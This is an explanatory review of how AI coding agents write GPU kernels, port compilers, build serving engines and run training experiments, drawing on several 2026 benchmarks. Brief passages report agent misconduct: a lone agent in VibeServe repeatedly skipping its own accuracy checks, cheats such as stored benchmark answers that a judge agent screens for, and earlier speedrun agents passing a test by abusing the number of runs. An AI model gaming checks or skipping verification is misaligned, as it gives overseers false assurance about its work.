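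A program that computes this formula exactly as written leaves most of a GPU's computing power unused. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the state has 16,384 entries and each token takes about 115,000 operations. A kernel that reads the state from main memory and writes it back for every token, in 16-bit numbers, moves about 65,500 bytes. It therefore does under two operations per byte, while an H100 is limited by memory below about 295. Keeping the state on the chip removes most of the memory traffic, but each step still multiplies a matrix by a single vector, which makes poor use of the tensor cores. Each token also has to wait for the one before it, so a text of 8,192 tokens takes 8,192 sequential steps.

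The remedy is to process the tokens in chunks of, say, 64. Some algebra turns the rule into

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + u_t k_tᵀ, where u_t = β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t)

so each token only adds one correction, u_t, under its own key. Let S_0 be the state at the start of the chunk, and let γ_t be the product of α_1 to α_t, which is the total fading up to token t. The state before token t is then a faded copy of S_0 plus faded copies of the earlier corrections. Substituting this into the formula for u_t gives

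u_t = β_t [v_t − γ_t S_0 k_t − Σ_{i<t} (γ_t/γ_i)(k_i · k_t) u_i]

The intermediate states no longer appear, and the only unknowns are the 64 corrections. A kernel can calculate all the dot products k_i · k_t at once by multiplying the matrix of keys by its own transpose, and all the terms S_0 k_t with one more matrix product. Each correction depends only on earlier ones, so the kernel solves a small triangular system of equations. A few more matrix products give the outputs for the whole chunk and the state for the next one. This method takes about a third more arithmetic than processing one token at a time, but nearly all of it can run on the tensor cores, and 8,192 tokens now take 128 sequential steps.

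People found this form before any agent wrote a kernel for it, and it is not obvious from the original formula. But it gives the same results as the original apart from rounding, so an agent searching for such a form could check each attempt against the slow version. Mamba-2 would have failed that check because it changed the function itself. Agents therefore have a better chance of finding an exact rearrangement of a layer than a good substitute for it.

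### A contest that supplied the form

The gated delta rule was one of three tracks in the FlashInfer AI Kernel Generation Contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems. The others were DeepSeek's sparse attention and a mixture-of-experts layer (which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks) in 8-bit arithmetic. All kernels had to run on the B200. The organisers split the gated delta rule into a kernel for generating text and one for processing prompts, and they specified the second in its chunked form, so contestants didn't have to discover that form themselves.

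The contest drew 245 submissions. The SyFI team's fully autonomous entry took first place for the gated delta rule, and another took third for sparse attention. Kamahori and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 interchangeably. They note that their agent-assisted entry for the gated delta rule came second, "behind the hands-off one", but the contest ranked the two modes separately, so we can't tell from the placings which kernel was faster. The hints people gave in the assisted mode were short, but some contained expertise. In one, they told the agent that the workload with the smallest speed-up had small inputs and that the kernel's schedule should adapt to the size.

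Baidu's team (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared autonomous and assisted kernels more directly in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, using the same workloads for both. The team measured the speed-ups itself, relative to the FlashInfer kernels that the organisers supplied.

| Operation | Autonomous | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 8-bit | 0.27 | 1.62 |
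| Sparse attention, indexer | 3.81 | 18.05 |
| Sparse attention, main kernel | 14.54 | 29.68 |
| Gated delta rule, prompts | 1.03 | 13.70 |
| Gated delta rule, generation | 0.83 | 1.12 |

People made the biggest difference on prompts for the gated delta rule, where the assisted kernel was more than 13 times as fast as the autonomous one. Shui and colleagues attribute the assisted kernel's gain over the baseline to replacing the main algorithmic path, which is more a change of form than of tuning. Their engineers collected reference kernels, told the agents to search GitHub, and switched models or programming languages when progress stalled. However, the autonomous kernels came from a different search system, so the human help may not account for the whole gap. SyFI's win suggests that a better autonomous system could have closed some of it.

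All five operations already had kernels in FlashInfer, and the gated delta rule also had the public Triton kernels that vLLM uses. For mixture-of-experts layers, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* reports an official speed-up of 1.71 over FlashInfer, slightly above the assisted track's reported top score of 1.68. The contest is good evidence that agents can produce much faster code when they start from a known form and existing code for it, but weak evidence about how they would do on a layer that has neither.

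### Handing agents the expert's design

*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a more informative experiment, measuring how much better agents do when given an expert's design. The experiment used 26 kernel tasks on the B200, drawn from projects such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention. Each agent attempted every task once with the design and once without it, with up to 350 turns per attempt. The design had three levels: the algorithmic idea, the flow of data through the chip, and low-level tricks such as giving groups of threads different roles. It contained no source code or tuned settings. The agents had to write in Triton and could not call existing versions of the operation.

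One task comes from Muon, a method for turning gradients into weight updates. Muon applies a polynomial to a large rectangular matrix, for example 4,096 by 11,008, in five rounds. Each round multiplies the matrix by its transpose to get a 4,096-by-4,096 square, does some arithmetic on the square, and multiplies the large matrix by the result. The five rounds therefore take ten products involving the large matrix. The expert combines successive rounds using only the squares, and goes back to the large matrix once partway through, to limit rounding errors, and once at the end. This reduces the large products to four but adds more small ones.

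A change like this alters the arithmetic, which also changes the hardware limit on speed. Some Muon kernels therefore ran faster than the limit that NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench method calculates from the original formula. Li and colleagues dropped that measure and instead compared running times with those of the first correct kernels written by another model, Fable 5. A score of 2 means twice as fast as Fable 5's kernel, and a failed task counts as 0.5.

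| Model | Without the design | With the design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| All five | 1.46 | 1.95 |

The experts' own kernels scored 2.33. Giving agents the design closed about three-fifths of their average gap with the experts, measured in ratios. Opus 4.8 nearly matched the experts once it had the design, which suggests it could write the code well enough and mostly lacked the idea. The two weakest models gained little speed even with the design, so their ability to write the code was also a serious limit.

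The full design includes low-level tricks, which have more to do with writing the code than with its form. To separate the two, Li and colleagues gave the three strongest models the levels of the design one at a time. On average, the algorithmic idea alone brought the largest gain. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the low-level tricks then helped more than the data flow.

Another of their results is evidence against this. They asked each model for a written design without code and had a Qwen model grade it. GPT-6 Astra scored 73 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72, yet Astra's unaided kernels were about twice as fast as Sol's. If the grades are roughly right, Astra's kernels were faster because it implemented its designs better. The grades are a crude measure, though, and most of the team works at Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

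Astra also beat the experts without any help, which seems to be strong evidence against the objection. There are two reasons for caution. An agent could specialise its kernel for each registered input size, whereas one expert implementation had to handle every size in a task. More importantly, the experts' code comes from public projects, so Astra's training data may have covered many of these designs. A cleaner test would give the agent only the slow formula for an operation invented after the model's training ended.

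Opus 4.8 cost about $24 per task in model fees without the design and $32 with it, which is cheap compared with expert labour. If a person can describe a good idea for a new layer in a few pages, having an agent write a first fast kernel for it is no longer the expensive part of the work.

### Chips with new instruction sets

With unfamiliar chips, by contrast, the operation is well known but the programming language isn't. In *KernelCraft*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents write assembly code, the lowest-level code that people normally write, for three accelerators with unusual instruction sets (the basic commands a chip can carry out). PLENA, which ran in a simulator, and AMD's neural processor each have their own instruction set. Google's Coral adds vector instructions to RISC-V, an open standard.

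The agents received the chip's documentation and tools to check syntax, run the code and compare its output with the right answer. There were 23 machine-learning tasks, each in five configurations, although not every chip supports every task. The easiest were single operations such as a softmax. Composite operations included attention, and the hardest tasks were whole blocks of a network. Agents had 15, 20 or 25 rounds depending on the level. GPT-5.2 did best of the four models. These are the numbers of kernels it got right:

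| Difficulty | PLENA | AMD | Coral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 37 of 50 | 16 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Composite operations | 19 of 40 | 3 of 35 | 1 of 10 |
| Whole blocks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

Gemini 3 Flash came second and produced the only correct whole block, on Coral. Claude Sonnet 4 got 17 kernels right across all three chips, and DeepSeek R1 got three. Nie and colleagues first published their results in February 2026, so these models are now old, and stronger ones would probably do a good deal better. But performance falls so steeply from single operations to whole blocks that it would be risky to assume newer models have eliminated the drop.

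In follow-up tests, the same system wrote correct code for all ten tasks on an ordinary RISC-V processor, and it succeeded just as often without a description of the instruction set. RISC-V is common in training data, so the model evidently knew the instruction set already. For PLENA, it had to rely on documentation. The instructions given to the agent were about 15,000 tokens long, nearly three times as long as those for AMD's chip, and Nie and colleagues think this partly explains the better results on PLENA.

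Given one correct attention kernel for PLENA, GPT-5.2 also did better on a related form of attention, succeeding on four configurations in five instead of one. Gemini 3 Flash gained much less from examples, and five attempts per task is a small sample. The result is still encouraging for a rebuild, because a team can write one example by hand and have agents write the rest.

Correct kernels were not always fast. Many matched or beat the chip's own compiler, which is easier to do on a new chip than on an NVIDIA GPU. In one case on Coral, the agent folded a normalisation step into whole-number arithmetic, a known trick that the compiler didn't apply, and made the code 3.34 times as fast. But for one type of convolution on Coral, the agent's kernels were much slower than an expert's hand-tuned ones. In the smallest configuration, the expert's kernel took 33,327 clock cycles and the agent's took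 269,239. In the largest, the agent's kernel took 63 times as long as the expert's and twice as long as the compiler's.

### Familiar languages on other vendors' chips

Teams will more often target a chip from another vendor that accepts a familiar language but has a less mature compiler than write assembly for a chip that nobody uses. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing Triton versions of 110 standard PyTorch operations for six platforms. One is NVIDIA's, three are from the Chinese firms Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and the paper doesn't name the makers of the other two. Each task had a 30-minute limit.

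Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 83 to 96% of the operations, depending on the platform, and 92% on NVIDIA's. With the GLM-5.0 model, AutoKernel, a system designed for kernels, dropped from 87% on NVIDIA's chip to 25% on Iluvatar's. A general agent with a strong model therefore transferred better than specialised software with a weaker one, though the test doesn't separate the effects of the model and the software. Correct kernels could still be slow. On one of the unnamed platforms, Opus 4.6's kernels ran at 0.18 times the speed of the platform's own PyTorch operations, compared with 0.86 times on NVIDIA's.

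The same agent also used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other platforms as on NVIDIA's chip, and took 1.67 to 2 times as long. Some of this was due to faults in the platforms' own software. Moore Threads' software repeatedly rejected code that mixed two sizes of integer, and Iluvatar's compiler sometimes hung or crashed. An agent can work around such faults, but someone may have to fix the compiler before a large project can depend on it.

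Zang and colleagues also varied the operations, using only NVIDIA's A100. Opus 4.6 got 92% of the PyTorch operations right but only 68% of 50 specialised ones from vLLM, for which it saw the interface but not the underlying code. Four combinations of agent and model all failed on the same 13 of those 50, including versions of attention that use block-based memory, but on only 5 of the 110 PyTorch operations. The specialised operations may be harder as well as less common in training data, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

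Huawei's Ascend chips matter here because companies already train and serve large models on them. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers have to divide up and schedule each new variant of attention afresh for these chips. *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower task, in which agents try to speed up a working Ascend kernel. It has so far reported results for the easiest 17 of its 48 kernels. About 70% of the combinations of model and scaffold averaged a speed-up below 1.2×.

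The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, did much better, speeding up all 17 kernels and more than doubling the speed of seven. The scaffold also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.6 averaged 1.69 with Codex but only 1.05 with Claude Code. Two of the tasks come from the gated delta rule. The best kernel for computing its gates was 3.29 times as fast as the original, but GLM-5.3 in Codex submitted several attempts at the recurrence itself and none was correct. The low average in *AscendGYM* therefore reflects the typical agent more than the best one, but the harder kernels, including sparse attention, are still to come.

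According to a company statement, agents reproduced a software layer like CUDA for an accelerator from the chip company d-Matrix in ten hours, which goes much further than any of these tests. Nobody independent has tested the claim, and it means little unless we know which operations the layer covers, how fast they run, and how much existing compiler code the agents started from. Ten hours may be plausible for a basic version. In the tests by Zang and colleagues, Claude Code spent a total of 9 hours on the 110 operations on NVIDIA's chip and 18 hours on the slowest platform, but both chips already had a working Triton compiler.

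### From a changed layer to a new kind of chip

For a new layer that still learns by backpropagation, agents' success depends largely on whether the inventor already has a form of its computation that suits the chip. The inventor often will, because even a modest model is hard to train without one, and designers of such layers tend to choose rules they can run in parallel. Agents could then plausibly write competitive kernels in days, as they did for Gated DeltaNet, even if the only existing code is slow. They would be less reliable than on Gated DeltaNet, which had good public kernels for them to study.

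If nobody has found a suitable form, finding one could take longer than all the coding. Agents might speed up the search by trying exact rearrangements and checking them against the slow version, and GPT-6 Astra's results make that more believable than it was a year ago. An approximate substitute like Mamba-2 would take longer, because only training runs can test it.

A new learning rule is further from anything in these tests. Muon comes closest, but it only changes how gradients are used after ordinary backpropagation computes them. The kernels for a new rule might be no harder to write than those for a new layer, since they would still consist of matrix products and sums on familiar GPUs, but the training code around them would be harder.

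Agents would struggle most with a computation that suits no current chip, because both the operation and the chip's instructions would be unfamiliar. In KernelCraft, only the instructions were unfamiliar, and the agents still failed on almost every whole block. Newer models would do better, and thorough manuals and a few worked examples would also help, but people would probably have to write the manuals and examples first.

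## Agents building and porting whole frameworks, compilers and serving engines

A faster kernel helps only if the rest of the system keeps the GPU busy. Suppose one layer of a model runs ten kernels that each take 20 microseconds on the GPU, and the framework needs 50 microseconds on the CPU to launch each one. The GPU finishes each kernel before the next arrives, so the layer takes about 500 microseconds, although the kernels account for only 200. If an agent makes all ten kernels twice as fast, the layer still takes about 500 microseconds. The layer is slow even though the kernels and the launching code all pass their tests.

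Parts can also produce wrong results together, as when vLLM's attention and Mamba layers laid out the same memory differently. An agent working on a kernel gets a clear score after every edit, but in a framework or serving engine it may have to change several parts before any score improves, and a low score doesn't show which part caused the problem.

### VibeTensor

*VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep-learning framework that coding agents wrote at NVIDIA in about two months. The framework resembles PyTorch and has its own automatic differentiation and GPU memory manager, as well as interfaces for Python and JavaScript. The release has about 202,000 lines of code, including 64,000 for the core, 54,000 for tests and 56,000 for a separate collection of kernels.

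People set the requirements and priorities but did not read the individual changes or run the tests. For each goal, the agents wrote code, compiled it, and ran the tests closest to the change, then broader tests as the parts were combined. They compared selected operations with PyTorch's, and several agents reviewed the code for missing cases and unsafe patterns. When something broke, an agent usually added a small test for that fault.

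Some faults appeared only after the parts had run together for a while. In one case, a model's training error began to grow after many steps because the code reused GPU memory for gradients without clearing it first. A test that runs each operation once can easily miss this. The agents fixed the fault and added tests that run several training steps in a row.

Many of the individual kernels were fast. On an H100, the kernel for RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, was 6.3 times as fast as PyTorch's. In one training configuration, the attention kernel was 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's in the forward pass and 1.26 times as fast in the backward pass, even though PyTorch can call FlashAttention. But on small batches of prompts with grouped-query attention, the attention kernel ran at about two-thirds of PyTorch's speed.

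Whole training runs were much slower in VibeTensor than in PyTorch. A small GPT-style model took 80.6 milliseconds per step on an H100, compared with 13.9 in PyTorch. Across three small models and two generations of chip, VibeTensor took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long. The models learned about as well in both frameworks, so VibeTensor seems to calculate correctly. On four Blackwell GPUs, it processed only 1.7 times as many samples per second as on one.

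Xu and colleagues call this a "Frankenstein" effect, in which reasonable parts make up a poor whole. Their example is a lock that allows only one backward pass at a time in the whole program. The lock prevents overlapping passes from waiting for each other forever, but it also blocks independent passes. The CPU then falls behind, and fast kernels sit idle.

The lock probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown, because a simple training run does one backward pass at a time anyway. Xu and colleagues don't break down where the time went. They ran most of the fast kernels from PyTorch, and only some of those kernels have a version that works inside VibeTensor, so the training runs may have used slower ones. They attribute the slowdown more broadly to the agents aiming for correctness first, without an early target for the speed of the whole system.

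A team adding a new layer would keep PyTorch. VibeTensor is more relevant to a new learning rule, which would need a mostly new training framework. Two months is quick for building a working prototype, but VibeTensor's developers advise against using it in production, and their agents had PyTorch's design to follow.

### VibeServe

*VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents a speed target for the whole system from the start. The user supplies a trained model, a slow reference implementation, a program that checks answers against the reference, a benchmark, and a description of the hardware. The agents then write a serving engine for that one model, chip and workload. They start from an empty folder unless the user gives them an existing engine.

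An agent called the Orchestrator keeps a list of problems and ideas and picks the next one to work on. An Implementer writes the code. A Judge runs the accuracy check and reads the code for cheats, such as stored answers to the benchmark's prompts. If the Judge accepts the code, an Evaluator measures its speed, looks for bottlenecks and suggests what to try next. The system saves each accepted version so the Orchestrator can return to an earlier one.

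A whole engine is too large for one agent's context, the text that a language model can take into account at once. Agents often summarise their earlier work to make room, but the summaries can omit important details. VibeServe instead keeps the list of problems, a file of lessons and the history of changes outside any agent's context, and each agent starts its task with a fresh context. These records help the Orchestrator tell a bad idea from a good one that failed because of a bug.

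The agents can also consult 82 files of notes, drawn mainly from the source code of vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, and from research on serving. Kamahori and colleagues tested the system on seven tasks. The cost estimates combine language-model fees at list prices with GPU time.

| Task | Hardware | Baseline | Result | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | vLLM | Equal throughput | 25 | $744 |
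| Chat, Qwen3.5-397B | Four AMD MI300As | SGLang, tuned by agents | 2.33 times the throughput | 105 | $3,289 |
| Code editing, Qwen3-32B | H100 | vLLM | 5.95 times as fast | 8.7 | $289 |
| Long shared prompts, Olmo-Hybrid | L4 | vLLM | 3.45 times the throughput | 12.5 | $232 |
| Live speech recognition, Moonshine | L4 | vLLM with a plug-in | First token 1.69 times as fast | 8.7 | $294 |
| JSON output, Llama 3.1 8B | MacBook | Apple's MLX software | 2.6 times as fast | 3 | $90 |
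| Image generation, Show-o2 | MacBook and H100 | PyTorch | 6.27 times as fast on the MacBook, 21.4% less time on the H100 | 14 | $519 |

The Llama task is the mainstream case, for which engineers have tuned vLLM and SGLang for years. After 60 rounds, the agents' engine matched vLLM's throughput, came within 5% of vLLM's time to first token, and beat SGLang's throughput by 5%. That is impressive for 25 hours of work, though the agents had notes on the engineers' methods, and the agents' engine only has to run one model.

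Some of the larger speedups depend on the baseline. For code editing, the agents' engine uses the old version of a file as a guess at the new one and checks 16 tokens of the guess at a time. It is 5.95 times as fast as plain vLLM, but only twice as fast as vLLM with a small second model that guesses upcoming tokens. For image generation, the baseline was unoptimised research code.

The Olmo-Hybrid task is the closest to serving a new architecture. This model mixes attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, and every request in the test opens with the same 32,000 tokens. As with Mamba, an engine can reuse its work on the shared text only if it saved the state exactly where that text ends. vLLM can save the state every 80 tokens, which fills the memory, or at the end of each prompt, which doesn't help here because the last 128 tokens of each prompt differ. vLLM therefore reprocessed the shared text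 for every request. The agents' engine saves the state where the shared text ends. It failed the accuracy check for the first six rounds, but reached 3.45 times vLLM's throughput within 15 rounds.

A company with a new architecture would start from a position similar to these unusual cases, because existing engines would support its design badly or not at all. But the agents had some advantages the company wouldn't have. The main operations in these models already had public implementations, and the library has notes on models that mix attention with recurrent layers.

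In the image task, the agents also went beyond an exact copy. At each step, Show-o2 makes one calculation with the text prompt and another without it. On the MacBook, the agents' engine repeats the second calculation only every sixteenth step and reuses the old result in between, which raised the speed from 3.5 to 6.27 times the baseline. This changes the image slightly, but the checker accepts any image close enough to the original. A checker that measures the quality of the final result could likewise let agents try approximate substitutes for a new layer, at least in an already trained model.

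### A new engine or an existing one

Agents may do better writing a new engine than adapting a shared one to a new model, the way engineers adapted vLLM to Mamba. Kamahori and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-397B, which SGLang couldn't run on the MI300A because it lacked a kernel for the model's 4-bit weights on that chip. Agents adapted and improved SGLang in one 105-hour run and wrote a new engine in another. The SGLang run was ahead from about hour 50 to hour 72, but it ended at 1,637 tokens per second, compared with 2,242 for the new engine.

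A second comparison, with a smaller Qwen model on AMD's older MI250, gave a similar result. About 25 hours after the first measurement, the new engine produced 1,375 tokens per second, compared with 815 for the modified SGLang.

The agents could speed up individual operations in SGLang, but they struggled with improvements that involved several parts of the engine. One example was speculative decoding, in which the engine guesses some tokens ahead and checks them together. A recurrent layer overwrites its state at each token, so the engine must be able to undo a wrong guess. The new engine for the MI250 keeps two copies of the state and switches to the second only if the guess was right. In SGLang, the same change affects the memory manager, the kernels and the code that accepts guesses. The agents tried it twice in each comparison and never got a version that was both correct and faster.

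An existing engine is a better starting point when it already suits the model. Agents that started with vLLM, which supports Olmo-Hybrid, matched the new engine's performance in about half the time. Adding a modest new layer to an existing engine may therefore be quicker than building a new engine, while a more unusual design might justify building one. The new engine would lack many of vLLM's features, and nobody has measured how hard such engines are to maintain. All the tests ran on a single machine, whereas large companies serve models across many.

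The results depend heavily on how the agents are organised. On the Llama task, the full system reached about 10,000 tokens per second, while a single agent doing every job reached 617 in 35 hours and repeatedly skipped its own accuracy checks. Without the library of notes, the full team of agents reached 1,100. In a later test with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents reached 7,374 tokens per second after 15 rounds with the library and 1,156 without it. This gap is a concern for a new architecture because nobody will have written notes on its main layer, though notes on scheduling, memory and profiling would still apply.

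### Whether agents still need a compiler

A compiler turns a program into machine code in stages. Between stages, it stores the program in an intermediate representation, which is easier to analyse and transform than the original code. Engineers have to extend the compiler for each new kind of chip, so a rebuild would take less work if agents didn't need a compiler.

Sul and Ré (2026) argue in *Retire the Abstractions* that agents are making some software abstraction layers unnecessary. When they previously worked on whole-model megakernels for Llama, they couldn't keep all the details in their heads, so they built a software layer to hide some of them. Even then, they spent a couple of months fixing threads that interfered with one another or waited forever. In 2026 they used agents to write a megakernel for a mixture-of-experts model without that extra layer.

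The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler, want to keep a shared representation of programs, mainly for checking them. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes their argument from November 2026. They accept that agents may handle the low-level details, but don't want every agent to reinvent the tools for analysing its code. They have built checkers for memory access and for how threads wait for one another, and have defined their representation in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They can imagine a future without "a compiler that actually compiles anything", in which people and agents still use the representation to understand and verify programs.

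Apache TVM (2026) had already released TIRx, a kernel language built on such a representation, in June. When a chip gains a new feature, TIRx first offers it as a raw instruction, then adds a more convenient operation once a common pattern of use emerges. According to Apache TVM, a compiler can merge TIRx tasks into a megakernel because it can still analyze and rearrange their use of memory and threads. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) similarly turns a model into a structured schedule that agents can improve and a program can check for deadlocks.

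Together AI reached a different conclusion about what agents should work with. Its compiler, by Reyna Abhyankar, Dylan Lim and Simran Arora, uses agents to speed up the code that runs trained models. According to the passages Barber quotes, the team expected an intermediate representation to help agents understand a complicated engine, but agents working from the source code could ultimately produce faster results, even though they spent about 20% of their time reading it. Even an expanded version of the representation in PyTorch's compiler couldn't express some of the optimisations.

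Several other aids made the agents less effective. Agents with a "knowledge hub" achieved 25 to 31% less speed-up in the same time. Expert-written strategies did worse than the one-line instruction that gave Barber's post its title. Research and logging tools also hindered the agents, which spent up to 43% of their tool calls on understanding the systems instead of improving the code.

This seems to contradict VibeServe, where removing the library of notes made the agents far slower. Perhaps the results differ because Together's agents were improving an engine that already contained many of the standard techniques, whereas VibeServe's were writing one from scratch. How the agents received the notes may also matter, since VibeServe's see only a short description at first, then open the one or two files that fit the task. Barber, who works at Meta, observes that Together's list of failed aids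 reads like standard advice from about six months earlier, so which aids help may keep changing as models improve.

Fast and reliable measurement did help Together's agents. The team built a system for testing kernels at several levels and swapping them quickly. It also uses a formula to estimate the speed of different ways to split a model across chips, which rules out poor options before agents spend time on them. This is compatible with TVM's view, since an agent could write in whatever form gives the fastest code and then use a shared representation to check the result.

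### A language model in place of Triton's compiler

Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, tested how much of a compiler an agent could replace. They had GPT-6 Astra translate Triton kernels directly into PTX, the low-level language that NVIDIA's software turns into machine code. This skips nearly all of Triton's own compiler. The agent used test results and profiles to revise its code over several rounds.

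Across 22 kernels, the agent's code ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of tuned Triton. Simple operations ran within about 1% of Triton's speed, and 16-bit matrix multiplication was about equal on two chips but slower on the H100. The best attention kernel for the B200 was 1.37 times as fast as Triton, although five separate runs ranged from 1.08 to 1.37. The largest speedup, 3.34 times, came from a kernel for weights stored as single bits, which the agent's code unpacks directly into the form the tensor cores need. Most kernels cost less than $15 in model fees.

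Agents gained this ability very recently. In one matrix multiplication comparison, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.97 and GPT-6 Astra 1.00. The ability also seems to involve more than recalling familiar code. Costa and colleagues generated random kernels of about 150 lines that implemented no recognisable algorithm, and the agent translated every one correctly. They also gave it a kernel named after the ReLU function, with comments asking for a different function, GELU, and the agent followed the code. A new layer would look similarly unfamiliar, so this is good evidence that agents could translate one correctly, though not necessarily into fast code.

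But proving the translations correct was much harder. In one test, Costa and colleagues accepted a kernel only if Volta, a program that compares PTX code, could prove it equivalent to the Triton version. This cut the speed of matrix multiplication from 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's, and attention from 1.37 to 0.78, because Volta didn't support the newest instructions. After the team extended Volta from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, it could verify the agent's unrestricted code for ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten from recent research. But adding support for each instruction could also introduce a bug into Volta.

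These results support the concern raised in TVM. Agents can take over much of the compiler's work, but someone still has to describe the chip's behaviour precisely enough to check the agents' code. Costa and colleagues expect the method to be especially useful for new chips, where it might cost much less than writing an optimising compiler. However, they tested it only on three well-documented NVIDIA chips. The KernelCraft tests on less familiar chips suggest that the first kernels for a new chip would be harder to write, though those tests used older models.

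Agents can also help people change a compiler that many programs already use. At a conference in 2026, Neil Dhar of OpenAI described using its Codex agent to simplify Triton. The compiler used to automatically replace a multiplication followed by an addition with one combined instruction, which rounds slightly differently. OpenAI removed this step and added explicit calls wherever its own kernels relied on it. It didn't do the same for other companies' kernels, and Barber recalls people hurriedly searching through code when they learned that the change was already public.

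### Ports and the value of a working original

A port moves working software to another language, framework or chip. In VibeServe's image task, agents ported the main parts of Show-o2 from PyTorch to MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework. Their first MLX version, which also removed a redundant calculation, was 2.4 times as fast as the PyTorch original on the same MacBook.

NVIDIA has reported quick translations of code written in cuTile, its Python-based language for GPU kernels. Translating one matrix multiplication to Julia took about 4 minutes. In a separate port to Rust, 24 operators ran at 99.5% of the original's speed. Both versions use the same compiler, which handles much of the optimization, so the near-equal speed mostly shows that the translation was faithful.

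The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, moved 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Bun is unrelated to machine learning, but the port gives an idea of the possible scale. VibeTensor grew by about 3,300 lines a day. Part of the gap is probably because the Bun port had a complete original to translate, though the projects also differed in many other ways, including the models and computing budgets.

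An agent porting software can settle most questions by checking the working original. It can run the original on any input to see the right output, even in undocumented cases. The original also gives it a structure to follow, a speed to match and a clear point at which the work is finished. For a new architecture, a slow reference implementation can provide the right outputs for a small model, so writing the architecture's kernels and a basic serving engine is somewhat like a port. But the reference implementation can't show how to arrange memory for thousands of users or how to divide the model among many machines.

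A team can make more of the work resemble a port by first building a slow but complete version of the system. VibeServe's agents did this for Qwen3.5-397B, starting with simple PyTorch code that produced 12.8 tokens per second and ending with code about 175 times as fast, with an accuracy check on every change they kept. This approach is harder to use for training across thousands of chips, because a slow version might take too long to reach the conditions in which faults appear.

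## Agents on training code, data pipelines and experiments

An agent working on a kernel can find out within minutes whether its code is correct and how fast it runs, so it can make hundreds of attempts a day. Training experiments take longer. If each attempt needs a ten-hour training run, the agent can make only two a day, and each attempt uses far more hardware.

Experimental results are also noisy. Training usually starts from random weights and reads the data in random order, so two runs of the same code end with slightly different errors. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.0013, and a code change lowers the average error by 0.001. The difference between one run with the change and one without it has a standard deviation of 0.0013 × √2, or about 0.0018, so the better code will show a higher error nearly three times in ten. The agent would need about 30 runs of each version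 for the gain to be three times the standard deviation of the difference between their average errors.

A result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Suppose one design's error falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation. A second design's error falls in proportion to C^−0.07, but is 10% higher in the small test. The two errors are equal when C is about 117 times its value in that test, and at 10,000 times the second design's error is 8.5% lower. An agent that kept whichever design did best in the small test would discard the one that does better at large scale.

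### The nanoGPT speedrun

Agents do best at this work when the model size is fixed and the budget covers enough runs to average out the noise. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, meets both conditions. Contestants try to train a GPT-style model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on unseen text as quickly as possible.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, reports 153 runs in which 18 models worked on the contest without human help. The runs used a version of the contest that counts training steps, where contestants mostly change the optimiser, the part of the training code that turns gradients into weight updates. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs, no internet access and up to about eight days.

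The agents started with a well-tuned baseline that took 3,290 steps. The best human entry, which was still awaiting approval, claimed 2,600. Prime Intellect scored each model by how much of that gap it closed:

share of gap closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best. It got down to 2,726 steps, so it closed 564/690 of the gap, or 81.7%.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed |
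|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

These are each model's best results, which are better than its typical ones. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart, so the ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is little evidence of a real difference. Fable 5's 194-step lead is probably real.

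To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times with random seeds that it couldn't change. The average error had to be below 3.27859. This limit, slightly stricter than 3.28, left about one chance in a thousand of passing by luck. The margin implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs, as in the earlier example. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments had passed the test by abusing that choice. This time, hundreds of automated checks found no cheating.

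Almost every model found the same winning ideas, but the stronger models tested them more carefully. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea when their own code crashed. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful normalisation step this way. Stronger models tried borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when the result justified it. They also retested old ideas after changing the recipe. Opus 5 set a new record by revisiting a setting it had already tuned, and one late retest saved Fable 5 another 31 steps.

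In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered that the error varies much less between training runs that share a seed, which its instructions did not mention. It could then detect smaller gains with the same amount of compute by comparing two recipes on the same seed.

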